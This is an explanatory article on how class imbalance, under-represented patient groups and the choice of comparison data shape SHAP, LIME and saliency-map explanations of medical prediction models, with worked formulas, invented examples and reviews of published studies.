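# How class imbalance and under-represented patient groups distort explanations of medical AI

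## What do attribution tools show, and who is in the minority?

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In medicine, the inputs might be blood pressure, age, a gene variant or the pixels of a scan, and the prediction might be a diagnosis or a risk of death. Three widely used tools are SHAP, LIME and saliency maps. Researchers developed them because the most accurate models are often too complex to follow directly. Most medical records come from patients who do not have the disease in question, and from a few large demographic or ancestry groups. An explanation can therefore describe those patients better than it describes patients who have a rare disease or belong to a small group.

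A risk score for intensive care shows what these tools produce. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) used the records of 51,598 adults in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. Of these patients, 5,339 (10.35%) died in hospital. The study's XGBoost model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to estimate the risk of death from age, sex and the vital signs of the first 24 hours. In the bar chart for the model as a whole, average breathing rate has the longest bar (0.350), followed by age (0.267), the first recorded breathing rate (0.181), the lowest systolic blood pressure (0.143) and the last temperature (0.114). These numbers are in the units of the model's raw output, which for XGBoost is normally the logarithm of the odds, so 0.35 does not mean 35 percentage points.

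Karim and colleagues also drew waterfall charts, one per patient. Each chart starts at the model's average output and adds a bar for each input, pointing right if the input raised the predicted risk and left if it lowered it. The last bar ends at the model's prediction for that patient.

### SHAP

The bars in both charts are SHAP values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP on a method Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory for fairly splitting a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

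A hypothetical model with two inputs, breathing rate and age, predicts an average risk of 10%. For one patient, knowing only the breathing rate raises the expected prediction to 18%, knowing only the age raises it to 14%, and knowing both gives the model's actual prediction of 30%. If breathing rate is added first, it accounts for 8 percentage points and age for the remaining 12. If age is added first, it accounts for 4 points and breathing rate for 16. Each input's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, which is 12 points for breathing rate and 8 for age. Together, these make up the 20 points between 10% and 30%.

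For a model with $M$ inputs the same calculation reads

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs and $S$ is a set of inputs that come before input $i$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come first. The value function $v$ is the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known:

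$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

With no inputs known, this is the average prediction over all patients, which is the base value $\phi_0$. With every input known, it is the patient's own prediction. The scores therefore always fill the gap exactly:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with local accuracy and two other properties: a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

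The formula becomes much simpler for a linear model with independent inputs, where each score is $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the input's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the weight is 0.02 per breath, the average patient takes 20 breaths a minute and this patient takes 28. The score is 0.16. A patient who takes 20 breaths would score zero, however heavily the model relies on breathing rate, so a SHAP value is a comparison with other patients from the outset. (Lundberg and Lee print the base value of a linear model as its intercept, $b$. The scores add up to the prediction only if the base value is the average prediction, $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$.)

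Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a set of other patients, called the background data. Choosing a different set changes the scores. The number of possible subsets of inputs also doubles with each added input, so the intensive-care model, with about 40 inputs, has about a trillion. Lundberg and Lee showed how to estimate the scores from a sample of these subsets using weighted regression, and faster methods exist for models made of decision trees.

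### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some of its features switched off, and runs the complex model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

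Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which features are still on, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, usually by capping the number of features in it.

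Unlike SHAP values, LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction. How well they describe the model depends on how closely LIME's linear model fits it. If the original model's output is strongly non-linear even among close copies of the patient, any linear model may fit poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one can measure the fit on the altered copies and show it to the user with the explanation.

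### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that marks the regions with most influence on the model's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ changes as each pixel changes. For a greyscale image $I_0$ the map is

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I_0}$$

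The brightest pixels are where a small change would alter the score most. Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether that change would raise or lower the score. The formula uses no comparison patients, so the map measures the score's sensitivity at this one image, whereas SHAP measures a contribution relative to an average.

Pixel gradients tend to highlight much the same places whichever class one asks about. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked instead with the last convolutional layer of the network, whose feature maps $A^k$ each record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. They averaged the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each map, and used the result as that map's weight:

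$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heatmap shows only regions that raise the score for the class and omits evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also coarse. In some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and a small lesion can share a cell with the healthy tissue around it.

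### One patient or a whole cohort

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all cases. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, equates these with the individual and the population, and notes that explanations for a subgroup lie in between. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives an example of a local explanation. One intensive-care patient had a predicted risk of death of 0.84, and SHAP attributed 0.31 of it to the ratio of two blood proteins, C-reactive protein and albumin.

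The usual global SHAP chart is an average of local ones. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, a study of lung-cancer prediction in British primary care, give the formula:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(f, x^{(j)})\bigr|$$

Each bar in Karim and colleagues' chart about death averages one value per patient. Of the 10,320 patients in their test set, 9,252 survived, so about nine tenths of those values come from survivors. The chart cannot show whether breathing rate matters as much for the patients who died, or for those of a particular ethnicity, as it does on average.

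### Rare class and minority group

The word "minority" has two meanings in this field. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome with fewer examples the "minority class". Karim and colleagues use the phrase for patients who died, and Rai and colleagues use it for patients with lung cancer, who numbered 8,412 out of about 1.4 million, or 0.6%. "Rare class" is a less ambiguous name. Class imbalance is the large difference in how often the outcomes occur.

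A minority group consists of patients of a sex, ethnicity, ancestry or age band with few records in the data, whatever their diagnosis. In genome-wide association studies, which look for links between gene variants and disease, most of the world's population belongs to a minority group. Watson notes that people of white European ancestry are nearly 80% of the participants in these studies but about 16% of the world's population.

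A patient can belong to the rare class, to a minority group, to both or to neither. The counts below are invented and assume 50,000 patients, of whom 1% have the disease and 4% belong to the minority group.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Majority group | 480 | 47,520 | 48,000 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

The top-left cell holds only 20 of the 50,000 people because the two percentages multiply, and 1% of 4% is 0.04%. If the developers set aside a fifth of the records for testing, about four of the 20 end up in the test set. Even if the disease were twice as common in the minority group, the cell would hold only 40 people. Fixing one kind of rarity also doesn't fix the other. A developer who drops healthy patients at random until there are 500 people with the disease and 500 without removes the class imbalance,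 but the minority group is still about 4% of the data.

Real datasets also include few patients from some minority groups. *Potential source of bias in AI models* covers 15,601 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, of which 3.8% were of Hispanic patients and 2.9% of Asian patients. *Bias in vital signs?* used a database from 208 US hospitals and had 9,215 stays of White patients, but only 177 of Asian American patients and 84 of Native American patients. It excluded the last two groups for lack of data. At the death rate in Karim and colleagues' cohort, 84 patients would include about nine deaths.

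Numbers like these make it hard to tell even whether a model works equally well for everyone. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, divided its test patients into 78 subgroup cells. The median cell held 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, held 30. In its simulations, a comparison with 500 patients per group had a 9% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 in the fairness measure. The chance rose to 73% with 8,000 patients per group, but no cell in the audit was that large. *One Size Fits None* (2025) adds that a few patients with the outcome can skew results in small subgroups, which is why its confidence intervals for predicting death were wide. SHAP values averaged over so few patients are subject to the same chance variation.

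Having too little data on a group or disease can distort an explanation in four ways. SHAP compares the patient with background data, and if those are mostly healthy members of the majority group, the scores explain how the patient differs from them. A global chart averages over the cohort, so a pattern that holds for 4% of patients has little effect on it. A surrogate model such as LIME's may fit the complex model less closely for some groups than for others. The complex model may also have had too few examples to learn what matters in a small group or a rare disease, in which case even a perfect explanation of the model would show the majority's pattern. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), calls this last problem "representation-driven" and a poorly fitting explanation "explanation-model mismatch". The distinction matters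 for repair because new background data will not help a model that never learned the pattern.

### What an attribution does not show

An attribution describes how a model behaves. Inferring the causes of a disease from it requires a separate causal model of the disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings that have appeared in published applied papers, including the belief that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's score. This is false in the linear example above, where the patient's breathing rate had a score of 0.16 but one more breath a minute would add only 0.02 to the prediction. SHAP values also cannot show whether slowing the patient's breathing would prevent a death.

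Watson recounts a well-known case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care because they were at such high risk, and the extra care improved their survival. An accurate attribution would give asthma a negative score. This would correctly describe the model, but a doctor who mistook it for medical knowledge might send the patient home.

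### Three faults that look alike

People who complain about explanations of medical AI often confuse three faults. The explanation may misdescribe the model, it may accurately describe a poor model, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a sound explanation of a sound model.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treated explanations of positive predictions as rules and counted how often a case that matched the explanation did not get a positive prediction from the model. For LIME, this false positive rate was 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on three loan datasets, and for the other methods it was zero. This is evidence that LIME can be unfaithful, but the test did not include patient data. SHAP's guarantee that the scores add up to the prediction does not rule out the same fault, because the total can be right while the division among inputs is wrong. Whether such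 errors affect minority groups more is a separate empirical question.

The intensive-care model illustrates how an accurate explanation can accompany a poor prediction. When Karim and colleagues counted a patient as high risk only if the predicted chance of death was at least 50%, the model caught 97 of the 1,068 deaths in the test set, or 9.1%. A waterfall chart for any of the other 971 patients could correctly show why the model put the risk below 50%, even though the patient died. Much of this is due to the threshold. At 10%, the model caught 72.8% of deaths but raised many more false alarms. The chart shows neither the threshold nor the error rate. A faithful explanation of a bad model can still be very useful to someone who knows the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that told texts about atheism from texts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that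 it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers.

Even a correct chart can be misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor looking at a plot in which SHAP values for age rise steadily with age. The doctor may infer that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient if he were older. But the scores of other inputs, such as chest pain on exercise, can also change with age and lower the predicted risk. The inference is safe only for models that add up a separate effect for each input.

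Regulators already treat some of these faults separately. When the FDA (2024), the US regulator, authorised a sepsis tool called the Sepsis ImmunoScore, it listed model bias and incorrect interpretation by users as separate risks. The remedies for bias included clinical performance testing, and those for misinterpretation included an assessment of how people use the device. The FDA did not list explanations that misdescribe the score. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, later tested SHAP values in the tool's interface with 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians, who interpreted them correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the interface with the values. These results are encouraging about misreading, at least for simple questions about the chart, but reading the chart correctly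 does not tell a clinician whether the model works for a particular patient.

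## How does the comparison population change an explanation?

SHAP compares each patient with the background data, so even someone who reads the chart correctly can draw the wrong conclusion if they do not know which patients those data contain. In medicine, most of those patients usually do not have the disease or outcome in question.

### The arithmetic for one patient

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which adds up contributions to the log-odds of an outcome:

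$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Because this model only adds, filling in the unknown inputs from each background patient and averaging the outputs gives the same result as filling in the background averages $\bar b_j$. The value of a set $S$ of known inputs is therefore

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \bar b_j$$

Adding input $j$ to the known set replaces $\bar b_j$ with $x_j$ and leaves everything else alone. The change is the same whichever inputs came before it, so it is also the average over all orders. The result is the earlier formula for linear models, with the average taken over the background patients:

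$$\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - \bar b_j)$$

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this for independent inputs in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. It also holds for correlated inputs if the software picks the filler values without using the patient's known values.

If a share $p$ of the background patients died, the background average is

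$$\bar b_j = (1-p)\,m_j^{\text{survived}} + p\,m_j^{\text{died}}$$

where each $m_j$ is the average of input $j$ in that class. An invented example shows how much $p$ matters. A model predicts death from age and from blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The weight is 0.5 for each unit of lactate and 0.04 for each year of age. Survivors have an average lactate of 1.5 and an average age of 62, and patients who died have averages of 4.0 and 70. The patient is 72 and has a lactate of 3. The last column shows what lactate would score if it were 2.5 instead.

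| Background | Mean lactate | Mean age | Score, lactate 3 | Score, age 72 | Score, lactate 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 1.50 | 62.0 | +0.75 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 8.8% died | 1.72 | 62.7 | +0.64 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| 50% died | 2.75 | 66.0 | +0.125 | +0.24 | −0.125 |
| Deaths only | 4.00 | 70.0 | −0.50 | +0.08 | −0.75 |

Lactate is the main reason for the patient's high risk when deaths make up 8.8% of the background, but age becomes the main reason once deaths exceed about 38%. The score for a lactate of 2.5 changes from raising the risk to lowering it, because 2.5 is above the average of a typical intensive-care population but below the average of a background with 50% deaths. The predicted risk is the same in every row. When the background goes from 8.8% to 50% deaths, the patient's two scores fall by a total of 0.65 and the base value rises by the same amount.

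All of these scores are calculated correctly. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that, for any model, a SHAP value computed with background data is the average of separate comparisons with each background patient. The score of 0.64 is therefore a weighted average of the comparison with survivors (+0.75, weighted 91.2%) and the comparison with patients who died (−0.50, weighted 8.8%).

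An average score can hide large differences between individual comparisons. If 40% of the background patients died, a lactate of 2.5 would score zero, although it scores +0.50 against survivors and −0.75 against deaths. Merrick and Taly found the same problem in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest score of any input in more than 60% of the one-to-one comparisons. In a model of income, capital gains had a large score only against a small part of the background. The score was −0.70 against a cluster holding 4.4% of the reference records and −0.03 against the whole dataset. They recommend checking the spread of the comparisons before relying on the mean.

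Chance also affects the background, because software often uses a small sample. Merrick and Taly note that one standard SHAP program issues a warning if the user supplies more than 100 background records. A random sample of 100 patients from a population with 8.8% deaths would usually include between 3 and 14 deaths, and the lactate score in the example would fall from about 0.71 with 3 deaths to 0.58 with 14. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists background sampling among the reasons why repeated runs can explain the same prediction differently. These differences are small compared with the effect of deliberately choosing another population. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect if the training data and the full data have similar distributions. This is consistent with the formula, because two large random samples from one population have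 nearly the same averages. The argument does not apply to a balanced background, which has a different distribution by design.

### How a common outcome dominates a global ranking

A global SHAP chart depends on a further choice, which is whose scores to average. Researchers call these patients the explanation data. Suppose that 8.8% of them died, and that a feature has an average absolute score of 1.0 among the deaths and 0.1 among the survivors. Its bar in the global chart is

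$$0.088 \times 1.0 + 0.912 \times 0.1 \approx 0.18$$

A feature that scores 0.3 in everyone has a longer bar than one that matters more than three times as much for the patients who died. The order would reverse only if deaths made up more than 22% of the explanation data. A feature that scores 1.0 in a minority group making up 4% of patients, and 0.1 in everyone else, has a bar of 0.14. Balancing deaths against survivors would barely change that bar, because the group would still make up about 4% of the data.

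A programming notebook, *Model interpretability*, simulated a related effect. It used artificial data with 20 features, 10 of them useful, and gradually deleted cases from one class until there was one for every 200 in the other. At each step it trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The average absolute SHAP values of all the features shrank towards zero, whatever the size of the dataset. Averaging over the rare class alone separated useful from useless features again, and so did rescaling the scores to add up to 1, although both worked less well when few rare cases were left. Rescaling helps when every score has shrunk by a similar proportion. It cannot correct the order of the scores in the example above, because dividing 0.18 and 0.3 by the same total does not change which is larger.

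Part of the shrinkage comes from the background. If every patient in the lactate example had the average lactate of their class, and deaths made up the same share $p$ of the background and the explanation data, the average absolute score would be $2p(1-p) \times 0.5 \times (4.0 - 1.5)$. This is 0.20 at 8.8% deaths and 0.625 at 50%, so balancing alone roughly triples the length of the bar.

This makes it harder to interpret a study of type 2 diabetes by Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024), *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance and Stability*. Using 7,601 records from eastern Finland, they found larger SHAP values with balanced data. The top feature stayed the same across different amounts of data, but the ranking of the features below it changed. They used the same data for training and as the SHAP background, so balancing the data changed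 both the model and the background, and the results do not separate the two effects.

### When a group has a different normal range

The same algebra applies to a minority group whose normal laboratory values differ from everyone else's, such as people with the Duffy-null phenotype. They lack a particular protein on their red blood cells and have fewer neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The gene variant responsible is common in people of African ancestry and very rare in people of European ancestry. In *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection*, Legge, Christensen and colleagues (2020) found the genotype in 7,450 people, or 1.5%, in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. These people averaged about 2.8 billion neutrophils per litre, against 4.2 billion in other participants. Among Black participants, those with the genotype had no higher risk of infection than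 those without it (rate ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.13).

This example is hypothetical because no study measured SHAP values here. A model of the risk of serious infection has a weight of −0.3 for each billion neutrophils per litre and no input for the Duffy phenotype. Against a background like UK Biobank, with a mean count of 4.2, a Duffy-null patient with a count of 2.8 receives a SHAP value of −0.3 × (2.8 − 4.2) = +0.42. The chart shows the low count as raising the patient's predicted risk, although the count is average for people with this phenotype. Against a Duffy-null background, the same count receives a value of zero.

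The predicted risk has not changed, although the zero looks fairer. The 0.42 has moved into the base value, which is now the average prediction for Duffy-null people. If their lower counts carry no extra risk, the model overestimates this patient's odds of infection by about half. The Duffy-null background hides this overestimate, which the population background shows as a bar that a haematologist could question.

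The right average for the group is itself uncertain. Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts*, studied 122 healthy Duffy-null adults at a hospital in Alabama. Their median neutrophil count was 1.45 billion per litre, and at least three quarters fell below the laboratory's lower limit of 1.80. In the British data, only 21% of people with the genotype were below 2.0. If the Alabama median were used as the average, the patient's count of 2.8 would score about −0.4 and appear protective. The Alabama sample is small and comes from people whose blood a hospital had already tested for blood-group proteins, so the British figure is probably the better guide to the wider population.

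### The BalanceSHAP study

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested whether SHAP gives better explanations when half of the patients supplied to it died. They used data from 44,918 patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston intensive-care database that Karim and colleagues used. The in-hospital death rate was 8.8%. The 21 input variables covered demographics, vital signs and laboratory tests. They released their method as a software library, BalanceSHAP.

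Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death and left it unchanged while they varied the patients given to SHAP. Its AUC was 0.827 (95% confidence interval 0.814 to 0.841). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the background data, they drew training patients of whom either 8.8% or 50% had died. For the balanced explanation data, they kept every patient who died and an equal number of survivors, picked from three clusters so that different kinds of survivor stayed in the sample.

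They judged the results in two ways. First, they looked at beeswarm plots, which show each patient as a dot placed by SHAP value and coloured by the value of the variable. They marked 14 "abnormal points" that broke the general trend, such as a dot that went against the tendency for old age to raise the risk. Balancing the background data removed 11 of them, and balancing the explanation data as well removed two more. They concluded that the last one, a patient with very high chloride, was a genuine outlier.

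They also ranked the variables by average absolute SHAP value, trained new networks on only the top few, and compared how well those networks predicted death.

| Variables used | AUC, ranking from unbalanced data | AUC, ranking from balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Top 8 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| Top 10 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
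| Top 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The balanced ranking was better for very short lists, but the advantage was gone by 12 variables. The improvement did not grow steadily with the share of deaths. When deaths made up 20%, 30% or 40% of both sets of patients, the top five variables gave an AUC of 0.763, below the 0.772 without balancing. The largest gain, 0.014, is about half the width of the confidence interval for the full network. The gain could still be real, since each pair of models was tested on the same patients, but the evidence comes from one trained model and one hospital's data.

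The numbers Liu and colleagues report are also inconsistent. They say the explanation data came from a validation set with a tenth of the patients, which would be about 4,500 people, but they give its size as 8,982, which is a fifth of the patients and matches the test set. If these were the test patients, the study used the same people to choose the variables and then to score the models built on them.

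Neither measure establishes that the balanced explanations have greater fidelity, meaning that they reproduce the network's behaviour more closely. A dot that breaks the trend may be accurate. In a purely additive model with straight-line effects, two patients of the same age always receive the same score for age, so every dot follows the trend. But neural networks also learn interactions. If old age raises the network's predicted risk less in patients with a certain blood result, a faithful plot should show some old patients with unusual scores, and an explanation that smooths them away describes the network less well. The two dots that vanished with the balanced explanation data probably did so because those patients were no longer in the sample. The explanation data only determine who appears in the plot, while a patient's score depends on the model, the patient and the background.

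The test with the top few variables measures whether a ranking is useful for building a small model. The original network may rely heavily on both systolic and mean blood pressure, which carry much of the same information. A faithful ranking would put both near the top, but a new three-variable model would do better if an unrelated variable replaced one of them. Testing fidelity would require changing the original network's inputs and checking whether its output moved as the scores implied.

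Liu and colleagues argue that an unbalanced background probably overestimates the scores of patients who died, because it lowers the base value. This is an overestimate only if the balanced score is correct. Their results support balancing as a way to shortlist variables for a small model, but do not show which comparison a doctor should see.

### Which patients are the right comparison?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a simple example in which all the reference values are zero. Recoding men from 0 to 1 in the data changes a man's score for sex from 0 to −10, even though the model and the man are the same. Using the average as the reference avoids this problem, but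 the reference patient is then half male and half female.

The default comparison is with the whole population, which explains why a patient's risk differs from the average. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that "average" means nothing until someone specifies the distribution. Kumar and colleagues object that people ask for explanations when something differs from what they expected, and perhaps nobody who understands the situation would expect the average prediction. There may not even be a case with that prediction. This objection is serious when the outcome is rare, because most patients can have a risk well below the average while a few are far above it. A doctor treating a patient in septic shock did not expect an average risk and learns little from hearing that low blood pressure raised the patient's risk.

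Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. They examined a loan application that a model had rejected, with a prediction of 0.28. When they compared it with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared it with only accepted applications, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The applicant presumably wants to know how the application differs from successful ones, and including other rejected applications in the comparison obscures that.

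In medicine, the relevant comparison may be with similar patients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex had large scores. When he was compared with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, because being active is more unusual among older men. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping background patients by characteristics such as age and sex, which patients cannot change to reduce their risk. In their tests, which replaced inputs with the average for older men, the group-specific scores were better at identifying which inputs moved the prediction. This confirms that the scores explain the prediction relative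 to older men, but not that doctors should always use that comparison.

Comparing a patient only with others in the same group also has a drawback. If everyone in the background has the same sex or ethnicity as the patient, that input scores zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Someone checking the model for discrimination by sex or ethnicity would therefore miss it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* finds that if the background is narrowed further, so that it clusters tightly around the patient, only strongly curved effects still produce scores.

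Another option is to compare the patient with someone healthy, which suits the question of what is wrong. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) does this with the values expected of an average healthy patient. For images, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, go further and generate a healthy version of the patient's own image. They use Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP that compares an image $x$ with a single reference image $\hat x$:

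$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \hat x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C(\hat x + \alpha(x - \hat x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages how sensitive the model's output $C$ is to pixel $i$ as the reference gradually turns into the real image. For a linear model, this sensitivity is the weight $\beta_i$, so the formula becomes $\beta_i(x_i - \hat x_i)$, as before.

The usual reference is an all-black image. This fails for recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where dark areas can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing. In those areas $x_i - \hat x_i$ is close to zero, so the method gives the sign of disease almost no score. On three medical datasets, Geiger and colleagues found that generated healthy images led to more faithful attributions than black, blurred or random images, or a random set of training images. They also proved that the largest possible error shrinks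 as the reference gets closer to a perfect healthy version. The proof assumes that the healthy comparison is the right one, because it defines error as distance from the explanation that the perfect healthy version would give. The generator must also produce a realistic healthy version of this patient's image. If it was trained on few healthy people from the patient's group, it might change normal features of the group along with the disease.

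A balanced background is harder to connect to a clinical question, because no hospital sees a rare outcome in half its patients. It emphasises what separates the two outcomes, but two separate comparisons do this more clearly. In the invented example, the scores of +0.75 against survivors and −0.50 against deaths show that the patient's lactate lies between the two groups, which the balanced score of +0.125 does not show.

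SHAP combines the patient's values with those of the background patients. Whichever background is used, the result may be a person who could not exist, such as someone with a very high weight and a very low body mass index. Kumar and colleagues object that the model's outputs for such cases affect the explanation, even though the model has learned little about them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a model correctly classified as a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, the model classified it as healthy, although the tumour was still visible.

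One remedy is to take filler values only from people who match the patient on the known inputs, but this changes what the scores mean. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that accepts all men and no women, and ignores lifting ability. For a man who is good at lifting, ordinary background data give sex a score of 0.10 and lifting zero. With matched filler values, each scores 0.05 because the two inputs are correlated. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes matching as useful for detecting a model that relies on a protected characteristic through correlated inputs, but misleading for identifying which inputs the model uses. Matching also needs many similar patients. Among the 84 stays of Native American patients in the database from 208 US hospitals, few would match a given patient on even three or four vital signs.

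## What does training on a rare outcome do to explanations?

The BalanceSHAP study left the network unchanged and changed only which patients were supplied to SHAP. Developers more often change the model itself by rebalancing the training data, which means dropping, repeating, weighting or synthesising records until the rare outcome is common. In a study of lung cancer, models trained on different proportions of cancer cases ranked the inputs very differently, although in theory rebalancing should have little effect on SHAP values measured in log-odds.

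### The log-odds argument

Suppose a developer keeps each patient who has the disease with probability $s_1$ and each patient who does not with probability $s_0$, whatever their other characteristics. Among patients with inputs $x$, the odds of disease in the new data are

$$\frac{P^*(Y=1 \mid x)}{P^*(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{s_1}{s_0} \cdot \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. If $f(x)$ is the true log-odds in the original data, the new log-odds are

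$$f^*(x) = f(x) + c, \qquad c = \log\frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every patient. To balance the classes when a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the developer needs $c = \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, which is 2.2 for a disease in 10% of patients, 4.6 for one in 1% and 5.1 for one in 0.6%.

SHAP values are built from differences between expected outputs. With the same background data for both models, every value function rises by $c$, so the constant cancels:

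$$v^*(S \cup \{i\}) - v^*(S) = [v(S \cup \{i\}) + c] - [v(S) + c] = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The constant $c$ changes only the base value, so every input's score stays the same. The same is true of LIME if it is fitted to log-odds, because $c$ changes only the intercept of the linear surrogate.

This argument concerns the true log-odds, which a real model only estimates. A model trained on few cases will have more chance error. A model too simple for the true pattern can only approximate it, and the best-fitting approximation depends on the share of cases. If the background is fixed and the scores are in log-odds, any change in the ranking must come from estimation differences like these.

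The same change in log-odds changes the probability less when the outcome is rare. Near a risk $p$, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.006 at a risk of 0.6%, so on a probability scale the same contribution produces a bar about 42 times shorter at the lower risk.

The order of the bars can also change. In an invented example, an explanation compares an older heavy smoker's lung-cancer risk with that of two younger background patients. Age adds 1.5 to the log-odds in each comparison. Smoking adds 4 in the comparison with the patient who never smoked, and nothing in the comparison with the one who smokes just as heavily. The two models in the table learned the same pattern and differ only by the constant of 5.1.

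| Scale and training data | Base value | Smoking | Age | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, 50% cases | −1.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| Log-odds, 0.6% cases | −6.6 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −3.1 |
| Probability, 50% cases | 32.6% | +33.9 points | +21.6 points | 88.1% |
| Probability, 0.6% cases | 0.5% | +1.3 points | +2.5 points | 4.3% |

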